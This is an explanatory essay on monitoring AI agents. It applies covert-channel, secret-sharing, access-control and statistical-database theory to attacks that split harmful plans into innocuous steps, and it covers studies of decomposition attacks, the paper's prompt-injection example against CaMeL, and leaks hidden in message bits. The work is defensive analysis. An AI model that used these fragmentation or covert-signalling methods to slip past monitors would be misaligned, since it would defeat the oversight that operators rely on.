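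Xu also gave the models evidence from a second run, in which the assistant answered the same request after another customer's data had changed. If the answer changed too, the other customer's data had probably leaked. Models told to imagine the second run stayed at 50.4 percent. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the answers, they reached 90 percent. An operator with a weak monitor therefore has to find out whether the monitor overlooks evidence, which better instructions may fix, or never receives it.

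Hu and Wang tested monitors on attacks that spread a harmful program over messages from several agents. They used a score that is 1 if a monitor separates attacks from harmless traffic perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A trained detector that read one message at a time scored 0.82 to 0.84 when the program was simply cut into pieces, because the pieces still contained suspicious traces. When each piece resembled ordinary traffic, the score fell to about 0.5, and joining the pieces into one long text did not raise it. A monitor that tested whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object scored 1.

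### Covert channels that carry nothing separately

Covert channel analysts faced the same problem in the 1990s. Browne's *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (1994) describes a toy system with two secret inputs and three public outputs, each a single bit. At each clock tick, the system draws the outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the inputs.

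Each output by itself is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the secret inputs are. Any two outputs take each of their four combinations a quarter of the time, again regardless of the inputs. Every channel that uses only one or two outputs therefore has zero capacity. The inputs affect only whether the number of 1s among all three outputs is even:

| Secret inputs | Chance of an even number of 1s |
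|---|---|
| 00 | 3/14, or about 21% |
| 01 | 13/18, or about 72% |
| 10 | 1/4, or 25% |
| 11 | 1/8, or 12.5% |

Someone who watches all three outputs for long enough can tell which inputs are in use. These odds give the full channel a capacity of about 0.29 bits per tick, enough to leak a 64-bit key in about 225 ticks with a good code.

Measuring each output's capacity separately and adding the results would give zero. The sum of separate capacities is therefore not an upper bound on what channels can carry together. This is a problem for any capacity estimate that covers several channels, and Gligor's guide includes aggregation among the topics such estimates must address.

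Browne's answer was to ask separately whether the analyst has found enough channels and how much those channels carry jointly. He calls a set of channels complete if together they account for everything the system's output reveals about its secrets. In the toy system, a list that covers each of the three outputs separately is complete, even though every channel on it has zero capacity. A longer list with more complicated channels is incomplete if it leaves out one output. A complete list identifies the channels to measure, but the analyst must measure them together.

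Browne also proved that such systems exist for any number of inputs and outputs. In the family he constructed, the joint capacity was small and seemed to shrink as the system grew, and he suspected that this was true in general. The XOR scheme is a counterexample for any number of outputs. All but one of the outputs are random, and the last is chosen so that the XOR of all of them equals *m*. The joint channel then carries one bit per tick, while every smaller group of outputs carries none.

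One bit is also the most such a channel can carry. If all the outputs except the last reveal nothing, any leak must depend on the last one, which holds only one bit. More generally, the total number of bits that leave a system is always an upper bound on the leak. This bound is usually very loose, as the 16,000-bit email in the previous section showed, but it covers every combination of channels.

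### Steps that must do something

A share can be any number from 0 to 16, and all of them are equally likely. An agent can't fill its steps with random numbers in this way, because the steps have to work. A payment needs a real payee, and a command has to run. For perfect hiding, each step must also be as common in harmless work as in harmful work. Steps involving files that already look random, such as encrypted backups, come closer to this than most.

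A step can also be harmful in itself. Secret sharing hides what the pieces mean together, but not how much money each payment moves, so a spending cap still works.

Perfect hiding also takes a lot of data. As *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (2018) notes, any threshold scheme for an *l*-bit secret needs shares of at least *l* bits, and Shamir's scheme achieves this minimum. A reader with *k* − 1 shares knows nothing about the secret, and one more share reveals all of it, so that share must be at least as large as the secret. To leak a one-gigabyte file in ten shares that are all needed to rebuild it, an agent must send at least ten gigabytes. A limit on outgoing data would stop it much sooner than if it sent the file openly.

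### Where the pieces come together

Shares are useless until someone combines them. Shamir suggests a machine for signing company checks. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signature key, and the machine rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the check and destroys the key. It stores no secrets between uses, so the company does not have to protect it against inspection, but it does hold the complete key while it is signing.

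An operator can look for a similar point in an agent's work. If the pieces become a program that the agent must run on the operator's computers, a monitor can inspect the program just before it runs. Hu and Wang tested this with 50 attacks on one model. A monitor that decoded the assembled program blocked all 50, while one that saw all the pieces without decoding them blocked none. But they had told the successful monitor which family of encodings the attack used. They call it a diagnostic ceiling, not a deployable defence, since a real operator would seldom know the encoding family. A language model that had to work out the encoding itself blocked only 6.

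Having all the pieces may not be enough for a monitor to detect a harmful plan. In Shamir's scheme, any two numbers at different positions lie on some line modulo 17, so two unrelated numbers from harmless steps will also produce a "secret". The monitor has to identify which steps belong together and recognise a harmful result. A fifty-step trajectory contains 1,225 pairs of steps and almost 16 million groups of six. If many of those groups look suspicious by accident, testing them all will overwhelm the operator with false alarms.

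The pieces may also be combined somewhere the operator has no access. For example, a user can ask for parts of a task in separate conversations and assemble the answers on a private computer. The operator then has to look for the plan in its records of those conversations, which may mean pooling records from several agents or accounts.

### Ramp schemes

In a threshold scheme, the share that reaches the threshold takes a reader from knowing nothing about the secret to knowing all of it. *Ramp schemes* allow partial leaks in between, in exchange for smaller shares. The line 11 + 5*x* becomes a ramp scheme if both the 11 and the 5 are secret. Before a reader sees any shares, there are 17 × 17 = 289 possible pairs of numbers. One share cuts these to 17, and a second identifies the right one. Each share is half the size of the secret, which would be impossible in a threshold scheme.

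Iwamoto and Yamamoto (2018), in *Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, describe ramp schemes with three numbers, *k*, *L* and *n*. Any *k* of the *n* shares give the secret S, while *k* − *L* or fewer reveal nothing. Between these points, each extra share removes an equal part of the uncertainty:

H(S | *k* − *j* shares) = (*j*/*L*) H(S), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *L*

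If *L* = 1, this is an ordinary threshold scheme. In the line with two secret numbers, *k* and *L* are both 2, so one share removes half the uncertainty.

Even when the amount of leakage is fixed, its usefulness can vary. Iwamoto and Yamamoto give an example modulo 17 with *k* = 4 and *L* = 2, in which the secret consists of two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and R₁ and R₂ are random:

f(x) = S₁ + S₂x + R₁x² + R₂x³

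Any three shares remove half the uncertainty. The shares at *x* = 3, 6 and 15 reveal S₂ completely, because the other terms cancel in 7f(3) + 9f(6) + f(15), leaving 5S₂. The shares at 1, 2 and 3 reveal only a relation between S₁ and S₂. If the secret were a planned transfer, with S₁ as the amount and S₂ as the payee, a monitor with the first group would learn the payee's name, while one with the second would learn only an equation linking the payee to the amount, which might not help. A *strong* ramp scheme prevents partial leaks from revealing any part of the secret outright.

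*Optimal Ramp Schemes and Related Combinatorial Objects* (2017) describes *weak* ramp schemes, which provide a weaker kind of secrecy. A small group of shares cannot rule out any possible secret, but it may make some secrets more likely than others. A monitor that acts only on proof would get nothing from such shares, but one that assigns suspicion scores might.

Harmful tasks that are merely split into pieces resemble ramp schemes more than threshold schemes. Hu and Wang's trained detector did well on such attacks because the pieces still leaked information about the task. When each step leaks a little, a monitor that remembers earlier steps can add up the weak evidence, as port-scan detectors do. In a threshold scheme, the monitor has no evidence to add up until the last necessary share arrives.

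### A theorem about better classifiers

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues make a broader claim about per-step monitors in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The paper concerns AI planners that turn a routine-sounding business request into three subtasks. Each subtask passes the safety classifiers, but the whole plan breaks company policy. According to one of the paper's theorems, "no per-subtask classifier upgrade can close the gap."

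The argument uses a *fragmentation score*, which is 1 minus the highest score that any of the chosen classifiers gives to any subtask. By the first theorem, a plan escapes classifiers with a flagging threshold τ exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − τ. This follows from the definition. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, no classifier flags anything if the highest score is below 0.5.

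The second theorem is about plans with a fragmentation score of 1 that a separate judge has found unsafe as a whole. Ahad and colleagues infer that every subtask is safe and that the harm exists only in the plan, but a score of 1 means only that the chosen classifiers found nothing in the subtasks. A better classifier might find something, which would lower the score. The claim about upgrades follows from the total variation bound, but only with the extra assumption that each subtask has the same distribution in harmful and harmless plans.

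The paper's own results count against the assumption. When Ahad and colleagues asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans. In a separate test, the same model rated subtasks one at a time, and in 12 plans at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5, which was high enough for a whole plan to count as a violation. Ahad and colleagues accept that none of the plans was harmless at every step. They attribute the classifiers' failure to a reliance on surface wording. Xu found a similar shortfall in monitors that overlooked available evidence. A classifier that understood the subtasks better might therefore close part of the gap, but it is uncertain how much, because the model that rated the subtasks for Ahad and colleagues also wrongly flagged 36 percent of the requests they had rewritten to comply with policy.

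Ahad and colleagues recommend checking the whole plan before any agent starts work. Their plan-level judge, combined with fixed rules about where data may go, caught all 10 confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms on 8 harmless plans. But the test guaranteed the perfect detection rate, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the same judge had called it unsafe. The false alarm rate isn't circular in this way, but it is based on only eight plans. A judge that wrongly flagged 30 percent of harmless plans would still get all eight right about 6 percent of the time.

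## The Chinese Wall policy: rules that need a memory of past actions

Financial firms use a barrier called a Chinese Wall to stop a consultant who has read one bank's confidential plans from also reading its competitor's. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this barrier into a rule that a computer can enforce. A consultant may read either bank's files first, but may not then read the other's. Each read is harmless by itself, so a monitor that checks each step separately would allow both. Because the forbidden combination is known in advance, a monitor can prevent it by keeping only a small record of past reads.

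### Two oil companies and a bank

In Brewer and Nash's model, every file belongs to one company, and every company belongs to a conflict-of-interest class, a group of competing companies. A user may open a file if they have already opened a file from the same company, or if they have opened nothing in that company's class. To apply the rule, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks the matching cell when a user opens a file.

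Their example has one bank and two competing oil companies. A new user's requests might go as follows:

| Request | Files already opened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | None | Allow |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allow |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refuse |
| Oil Company A | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allow |

If the user had started with Oil Company B, the system would have allowed that request and refused Oil Company A from then on.

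A monitor without memory gives the same answer to the same request every time. If it lets the user open either oil company's files, the user can open both, one after the other. To prevent this, it must always block access to at least one company's files, even for a user who has read nothing yet. If it has to treat competitors alike, it must block access to both.

Brewer and Nash compared their policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military approach, which gives each person fixed permissions. With three classes of three companies, there are 27 ways to pick one company from each class, and a manager could assign each consultant one of these sets in advance. That prevents conflicts, but consultants can no longer choose their clients. If a consultant falls ill, a colleague can safely take over a client only if they have never opened a competitor's files, and a list of permissions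 doesn't record which files people have opened.

Letting consultants choose their clients freely can also leave a company with no one allowed to read its files. Suppose five consultants each work for a different car maker, and all five also choose Oil Company A. Nobody may then read Oil Company B's files. An operator who applied the policy to a pool of AI agents could run out of eligible agents in the same way.

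The record must also follow the person rather than the program. Brewer and Nash point out that if each program had its own record, a user could open one company's files in one program and its competitor's files in another. An AI agent that starts each session with an empty record would leave the same gap.

### Leaks through a colleague

Two users can break the wall together while each obeys the reading rule. Suppose one has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and the other to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first user copies Oil Company A's plans into one of the bank's files, the second can read them there.

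Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule for writing. A user may write to a company's files only if they cannot read any other company's confidential files. The rule exempts data disguised well enough to hide which company it came from. Brewer and Nash proved that, under both rules, confidential information stays within its own company's files, however many users there are.

The writing rule behind this proof severely limits consultants, because one who has opened the files of two companies can no longer write to either. Sandhu, another security researcher, argued that the model was too restrictive for a practical system because it treats users and the programs acting for them as the same thing. If the writing rule applied to each program separately, a consultant with two clients could still write a bank report in a program that had opened only the bank's files.

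### How much memory a rule needs

Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce with a given amount of memory and a given power to intervene. Each row of this table adds something to the one above:

| What the monitor has | Example of a rule it can enforce |
|---|---|
| Only the current action | No single payment exceeds 1,000 dollars |
| A list of which actions have occurred | No user reads the files of two competitors |
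| The full history, in order | Replies go out in the order in which bids arrived |
| The full history and the power to hold back or insert actions | Goods leave only as part of a completed sale |

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. He showed that such monitors can enforce the Chinese Wall policy, as well as a policy that sorts programs by what they do. Under the second policy, a program may either open a network connection, which classifies it as a browser, or read the user's files, which classifies it as an editor, but it may not do both.

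Some rules do depend on the order of past events. Suppose a purchasing agent receives bids from two suppliers and must reply first to whoever bid first. Once both bids are in, a monitor that records only which events happened, without their order, has the same record whichever bid came first. It must either allow a first reply to supplier A in both cases or refuse it in both, so it cannot enforce the rule. Fong used an abstract version of this example to prove that monitors with the full history can enforce strictly more rules.

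The result depends on what counts as an event. If the event is "900 dollars to this supplier", twelve such payments add only one entry to the list, so the monitor cannot count them. Including an invoice number in each event gives the monitor twelve entries to add up. Fong notes that if every event includes its position in the sequence, the list contains the whole history.

### Safety properties

A monitor that remembers everything still cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that forbid something bad from ever happening. More exactly, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the damage:

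σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. The proof relies on three limits of such a monitor. It observes only one run, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. It has no access to future steps, so it must stop a run that currently breaks the rule even if later steps would have brought the run back into compliance. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

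Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It allows everything in the first state, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message.

A rule that every paid order must eventually be delivered is not a safety property, because an undelivered order might still be delivered later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. A monitor can enforce a deadline of ten steps by halting the program before the eleventh, but halting can't enforce a deadline of ten seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

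Within these limits, the guarantee holds however cleverly the program behaves, and it has no false positive rate or detection rate. It requires a monitor that sees every relevant step, can stop the program, and cannot be tampered with by the program.

The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. Someone must define "send" in the rule about messages, and the definition has to include every way of sending. Schneider warns that a system may contain many, some of them buried deep inside it. Finding them all is the same problem that the developers of Secure Xenix faced with covert channels, and it is harder with an agent that can signal through a calendar or its choice of words.

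Many harmful plans have no exact definition. The US Army's rule on split purchases depends on what the cardholder knew when placing the first order, which the payment record does not show. An operator can exactly enforce a rule such as "no more than 1,000 dollars to one supplier without approval", but this also stops honest repeat orders. Nobody has an exact rule for "do not help with fraud", so a monitor that infers intent can have measured error rates but no guarantee of correctness.

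### Holding actions back

Real monitors can suppress an action or insert one of their own, as well as halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies such monitors and requires them to be *sound*, meaning that every action that reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that they preserve the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

One of their examples is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, before or after. If a customer takes apples first, a monitor that can only halt the customer must risk either allowing a theft or stopping an honest sale. A monitor that can edit the customer's actions holds back the taking until the payment arrives, then releases both together.

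With this technique, a monitor can enforce any rule that applies to each finite run separately. It withholds actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, monitors that edit can still enforce more than safety properties, but they can't enforce every rule.

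Holding payments back would help with the twelve 900-dollar payments. A monitor that checks the running total stops the second payment, but the first has already left the account. If the operator holds all payments until the end of the month and then checks each supplier's total, they can stop the whole split purchase before any money moves, though honest suppliers also have to wait to be paid.

The technique fails when the agent needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. An agent can queue an email and carry on, but it cannot use a search result that the monitor has not let it fetch. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if a monitor must pass on each permitted action before the program attempts another, and the program can attempt actions in any order, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit the program's actions.

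### Rules that compare several runs

Rules about information flow are harder to check, because a single run can't show whether they hold. Suppose an agent opens an email with "Hi" rather than "Hello". The greeting leaks a bit of information about the company's secret if the agent would have written "Hello" had the secret been different, but reveals nothing if it would have written "Hi" regardless. The agent's whole trajectory, including the email, is the same in both cases.

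*Noninterference*, which Gligor's guide used in the search for covert channels, requires that users without access to secrets would see no difference if the users with access had done nothing. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on what happens in another run.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. An ordinary rule P is a set of acceptable runs. A system whose possible runs form the set T obeys P if every run in T is acceptable (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, each described by all its possible runs, and the system obeys H if T ∈ H. For example, one version of noninterference requires that for any two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂, the system also has a run with the secret inputs of *t*₁ and the public events of *t*₂. An outsider who sees the public events then cannot rule out any secret inputs.

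A system that satisfies a rule of this kind can violate it after some of its possible behaviors are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a developer removes the first two options, the program always leaks the secret, even though it does nothing that the old version could not have done. Removing possible runs cannot break a safety property, because it cannot add a bad run.

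A monitor that watches one run can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, forbidding all messages after a file read stops the agent from sending the file's contents, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation sent after reading the canteen menu.

The other option is to obtain more runs. Some versions of noninterference require that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider keep looking the same, so a single pair of runs can prove a violation. Xu's test in the previous section compared runs in this way by repeating a request after changing another customer's data. An operator can do this with a test copy of an agent, but not with an email the agent has already sent. A finite number of comparisons also cannot rule out a violation.

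### The same messages with and without a leak

Collecting more messages may not help either. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what a monitor could conclude if it knew the exact probability of every message an agent might send, but not which private record was behind each one.

In their example, an agent reads an incident report and tells another system which of 16 teams should handle it. The report also contains a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is unrelated to the choice of team. Each message names the team and includes one spare bit, which an honest agent sets at random and a leaking agent sets to the private bit.

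| | Honest agent | Leaking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to the right team | All | All |
| How often the spare bit is 1 | Half the time | Half the time |
| Information about the whole report in each message | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The team and the spare bit have the same joint distribution in both cases, so even a monitor that knows the right team for every report cannot tell the agents apart. Pandey and colleagues proved that this uncertainty disappears only if, for each choice of team, either the message or the rest of the private record is fixed.

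An auditor who can see the private bit can distinguish the two agents, because the spare bit always matches the private bit in the leaking agent but matches it only half the time in the honest one. If the two agents are equally likely, an auditor who treats a match as a leak and a mismatch as honest is right 75 percent of the time after one message, and further independent reports would soon settle the question. But the auditor must then see the private data that the system is supposed to protect.

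Restricting the messages works without such access. Pandey and colleagues tested a format that keeps only the team. The receiving program used only the team anyway, so none of its decisions changed. They proved that the remaining leak is at most twice the rate of routing errors for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever team is right. In their test, this bound was 0.028 bits per message. The bound holds for any sender, even one that shares a secret code with the receiver. However, a person who relied on the short summary in the original messages would lose it.

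### Labels on an agent's data

An operator can track where each piece of data came from, as a middle option between allowing all messages and fixing their format. The low-water-mark policy, which Fong also analysed, is an early version of this idea. Each program has a level of trust, which falls when the program reads a less trustworthy file. The program can then no longer write to files above its new level. To enforce this, a monitor only needs a record of what each program has read.

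The policy is awkward for an AI agent because anything a language model has read may influence what it writes next. After one visit to an untrusted web page, the whole agent would drop to the lowest level and could then do very little, like Brewer and Nash's consultant with two clients.

CaMeL, a 2025 defense against prompt injection by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the agent's work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted data. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and is the only part that calls tools. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the operator's policies and allows or refuses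 the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the quarterly report to the accountant, whose address is in a recent email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address, fetch the report and send it. An attacker has planted their own address in the email. The quarantined model may return that address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The interpreter then blocks the last step because the attacker is not among the report's permitted readers.

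A per-step monitor would see only an email with an attachment going to a plausible address. The interpreter can block the email because the attached report has carried its label since the agent fetched it. An ordinary sandbox, which limits which services an agent can reach, would not help much here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

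*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which also tracks labels as the agent works. FIDES can hide selected information from the model that plans the agent's actions, so untrusted text does not have to influence every later decision.

Both systems keep most of the agent's usefulness in tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring how agents cope with prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing tasks about as well as comparable systems. The FIDES paper reports that its agent could securely do a wide range of tasks, with a modest loss of usefulness compared with agents without such protection.

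Some of the loss follows from CaMeL's design. If untrusted text cannot change the plan, a user cannot ask the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. The operator also has to write the policies and keep the lists of permitted readers up to date. If the accountant is missing from the report's list, the agent cannot send the report even to the right address.

The guarantees cover only how labelled data moves, so the agent's work can still be wrong. If planted text makes the quarantined model return a false delivery date, the agent may send that date to someone entitled to read it, and no policy on readers is broken. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that passes directly from one value to another but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if a plan sends a reminder only when a confidential balance is negative, the reminder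 reveals something about the balance even if its text contains no confidential data.

Analysing the plan before it runs could find some of these leaks, because the analysis can consider every path through the code, not just the one the agent takes. This is how a program analyser can go beyond the monitors in Schneider's theorem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python makes such analysis difficult, partly because errors can change which instructions run next. It suggests a stricter language that would allow information-flow checks before the plan starts.

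Plans that involve several agents need further care. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which text planted in a database reaches one agent and then a second, which coordinates the work. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both agents because each receives it as tool output. But if an agent received the same text as unlabeled instructions, it would have no basis for treating the text as untrusted.

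CaMeL also trusts the user's request. If a user splits a fraud into ordinary-looking tasks, every request comes from that trusted user, so the labels trigger a warning only if a task moves data where it should not go. Labels are better suited to keeping outsiders' instructions from influencing the agent's decisions and keeping confidential files from outsiders.

Even for confidential files, a label records where a value came from but not how much it reveals. The average of a thousand salaries carries the labels of all thousand, although it reveals little about any one person. A strict policy would refuse to release it. A policy that makes an exception for averages must also limit how many it releases, because several averages together can reveal a single salary.

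## Statistical databases: limiting what many harmless queries reveal together

A statistical database answers questions about groups of people, such as the total salary in a department, but keeps each person's record confidential. Census offices and hospitals have to do this because researchers need statistics but usually have no right to see the records behind them. Checking each query separately cannot reliably protect those records, because users can combine the answers.

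### Two totals and one salary

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz use an imaginary college with twelve employees, seven men and five women. These are the women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | 25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | 15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | 22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | 3,000 |
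| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | 25,000 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a computer science professor and wants to find her salary. The database refuses questions about a single person, so the user asks for the total salary of the women, which is $90,000. The user then asks for the total for women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary. Two more queries, for the number of people in each group, confirm that the groups differ by only one person.

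A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. If the minimum is two, the database must also refuse groups of eleven or twelve, because a user could otherwise subtract everyone else's total from the whole payroll. But the two totals above cover five and four people, so the database still releases them.

Denning and colleagues call a group that helps to isolate someone in this way a *tracker*. "Women who are not computer science professors" works only for Dodd, but a *general tracker* works for anyone. In this college, "men" is one. The men earn 104,000 dollars in total and the women 90,000, so the payroll is 194,000. The user next asks for the total for the men plus any female computer science professor, which is 119,000, and for the women plus any female computer science professor, which is 90,000. These two groups together count Dodd twice and everyone else once:

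119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000

If the minimum group size is *k*, any group that contains at least 2*k* people and leaves out at least 2*k* works as a general tracker. Such groups are easy to find. Under the simplifying assumption that every value in a category is equally common, more than 99 percent of possible groups often qualify.

Raising the minimum group size makes the database less useful before it makes the data safe. With a minimum of four, the college's database would answer only questions about groups of four to eight people. No general tracker exists under that rule, but Denning and colleagues could still work out Dodd's political contributions by using two groups together.

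### Remembering past queries

In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer classify a minimum group size as a "memoryless" control. A per-step monitor is also memoryless. Access rules that do keep some record may still not record which information has been released. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton noted that even systems that track where data came from had no notion "of a history of information already given out".

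The database could use that history to refuse any query whose group overlaps too much with an earlier group. This stops trackers but also blocks ordinary research. After releasing the total for all employees, the database could hardly release anything else, since every other group overlaps with that one.

A more precise method, the *audit expert* of Chin and Ozsoyoglu, works out what a user could calculate from all the answers so far. It keeps a table with a column for each person and a row for each independent query. For the two totals above, the women's columns would be:

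| | Cook | Dodd | Flynn | Irons | Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A row with a single 1 means the user could calculate that person's salary exactly, so the system refuses the second query. Denning and Schlorer considered the method practical for small databases, because the work for each query grows with the square of the number of people. But it doesn't stop a user from learning that a salary lies within a narrow range. It also lets a user learn the total for two people, one of whom could then subtract their own salary to find the other's.

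Refusing a query can also leak information. In an example from Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the system refuses. If the numbers can take any value, the answer would reveal an individual number only if all three were 5, so the refusal tells the user that they are. Kenthapadi's *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* reports that an attacker could use some earlier auditing systems to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

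In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called *simulatable auditing*. The system decides whether to refuse by using only the questions asked and the answers already given, so the user could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. This makes the system refuse more often. After giving the sum of 15, it must refuse to give the largest number even if the three numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the answer would have been safe. An AI monitor that consults confidential data to decide whether to block an agent's message has the problem that simulatable auditing avoids, because anyone who notices the block learns something about the data.

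### Rebuilding a table from approximate answers

A database can also give approximate answers. If it adds new random noise each time, a user can repeat a question and average the replies to remove most of the noise. The database can prevent this by always giving the same reply to the same question. But in 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that even this doesn't protect the data if the answers are too accurate and the user can ask enough different questions.

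*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. Suppose a database holds a secret yes or no for each of 100 people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to 5. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 100 guesses whose count for each group is within 5 of the answer given. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition.

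Any list that passes this test is right for at least 80 people. Suppose a list were wrong for more than 20. It would then be wrong in the same direction for at least 11 of them, for example by giving "no" where the truth is "yes". One of the attacker's questions covered exactly those 11 people. Their true count is 11, so the database's answer was at least 6. The list would give a count of 0, which is too far from that answer to pass the test.

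Asking about every group takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible in practice. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient version for more accurate answers, those with errors well below √*n*, where *n* is the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100 people, or 1 percent. This version asks random questions, and the number it needs is proportional to *n*.

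The attacks also work on real systems. Researchers rebuilt data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect privacy with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data products from the 2020 census.

Preventing reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy either. If a system answered every question from a random half of its records, an attacker could never reconstruct the other half, but the people in the half it used would have no protection.

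### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what a user sees. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues described a database that calculates the true answer and adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution. A noisy method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible answers:

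Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make an answer at most 10.5 percent more likely. For a question about how many people have some property, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 people, which hardly matters in a city of a million.

In the college, it would keep a user from learning much about Dodd by subtracting one salary total from another, but it would also make the totals useless. If the highest possible salary is 25,000 dollars, one employee can change a total by up to that amount, so the average noise would be 250,000 dollars, more than the whole payroll.

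The total loss of privacy is at most the sum of the losses from each query, provided the database draws the noise independently each time. The reason is that the factors multiply, and exp(0.1) multiplied by itself ten times is exp(1). For ten queries at 0.1 each:

10 × 0.1 = 1, and exp(1) ≈ 2.72

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Dodd gave money to a political party. One answer can raise this to at most 52.5 percent, and ten answers to at most 73 percent. A hundred answers could multiply the odds by up to exp(10), or about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

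An operator can therefore set a *privacy budget* of 1, deduct 0.1 for each query, and stop after the tenth. Refusing the eleventh reveals nothing about the data, because the refusal depends only on the number of queries. To answer a hundred queries with the same budget, the operator must reduce ε to 0.01 for each, which raises the average noise in a count from 10 people to 100.

Unlike the audit expert, the operator does not have to work out which questions are dangerous in combination, as long as the queries stay within the budget. The bound holds for any questions in any order, whatever the user already knows. Repeating a question to average out the noise uses up the budget like any other query.

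Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* presents differential privacy as a response to a problem that would remain even if access and information flow were fully controlled, so it does not replace access rules. It also does not hide facts about the population. If a study finds that most people in some occupation earn about 15,000 dollars, a user can guess the salary of anyone in that occupation, including people who did not take part in the study.

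### Forbidden answers from a language model

Decomposition lets a user draw similar inferences from a language model's replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) likens filters on single replies to early attempts to protect databases by removing names, which failed because people could still be identified from combinations of other details. In the paper's tests on questions about hazardous knowledge, decomposition extracted more information than a common method of tricking the model into answering directly.

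Their alternative is to limit how much a series of replies helps someone towards a forbidden answer. Let P(*a*) be a user's initial belief that *a* is the right answer, and P(*a* | replies) the belief after seeing the replies. The leakage is a sum over the forbidden answers:

Leakage = Σ P(*a* | replies) × log₂ [P(*a* | replies) / P(*a*)]

If the user's belief in one forbidden answer rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is about 2.9 bits. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, the leakage is only about 0.03 bits, even though the belief again grows ninefold. Unlike mutual information, this measure doesn't count what the user learns about permitted answers.

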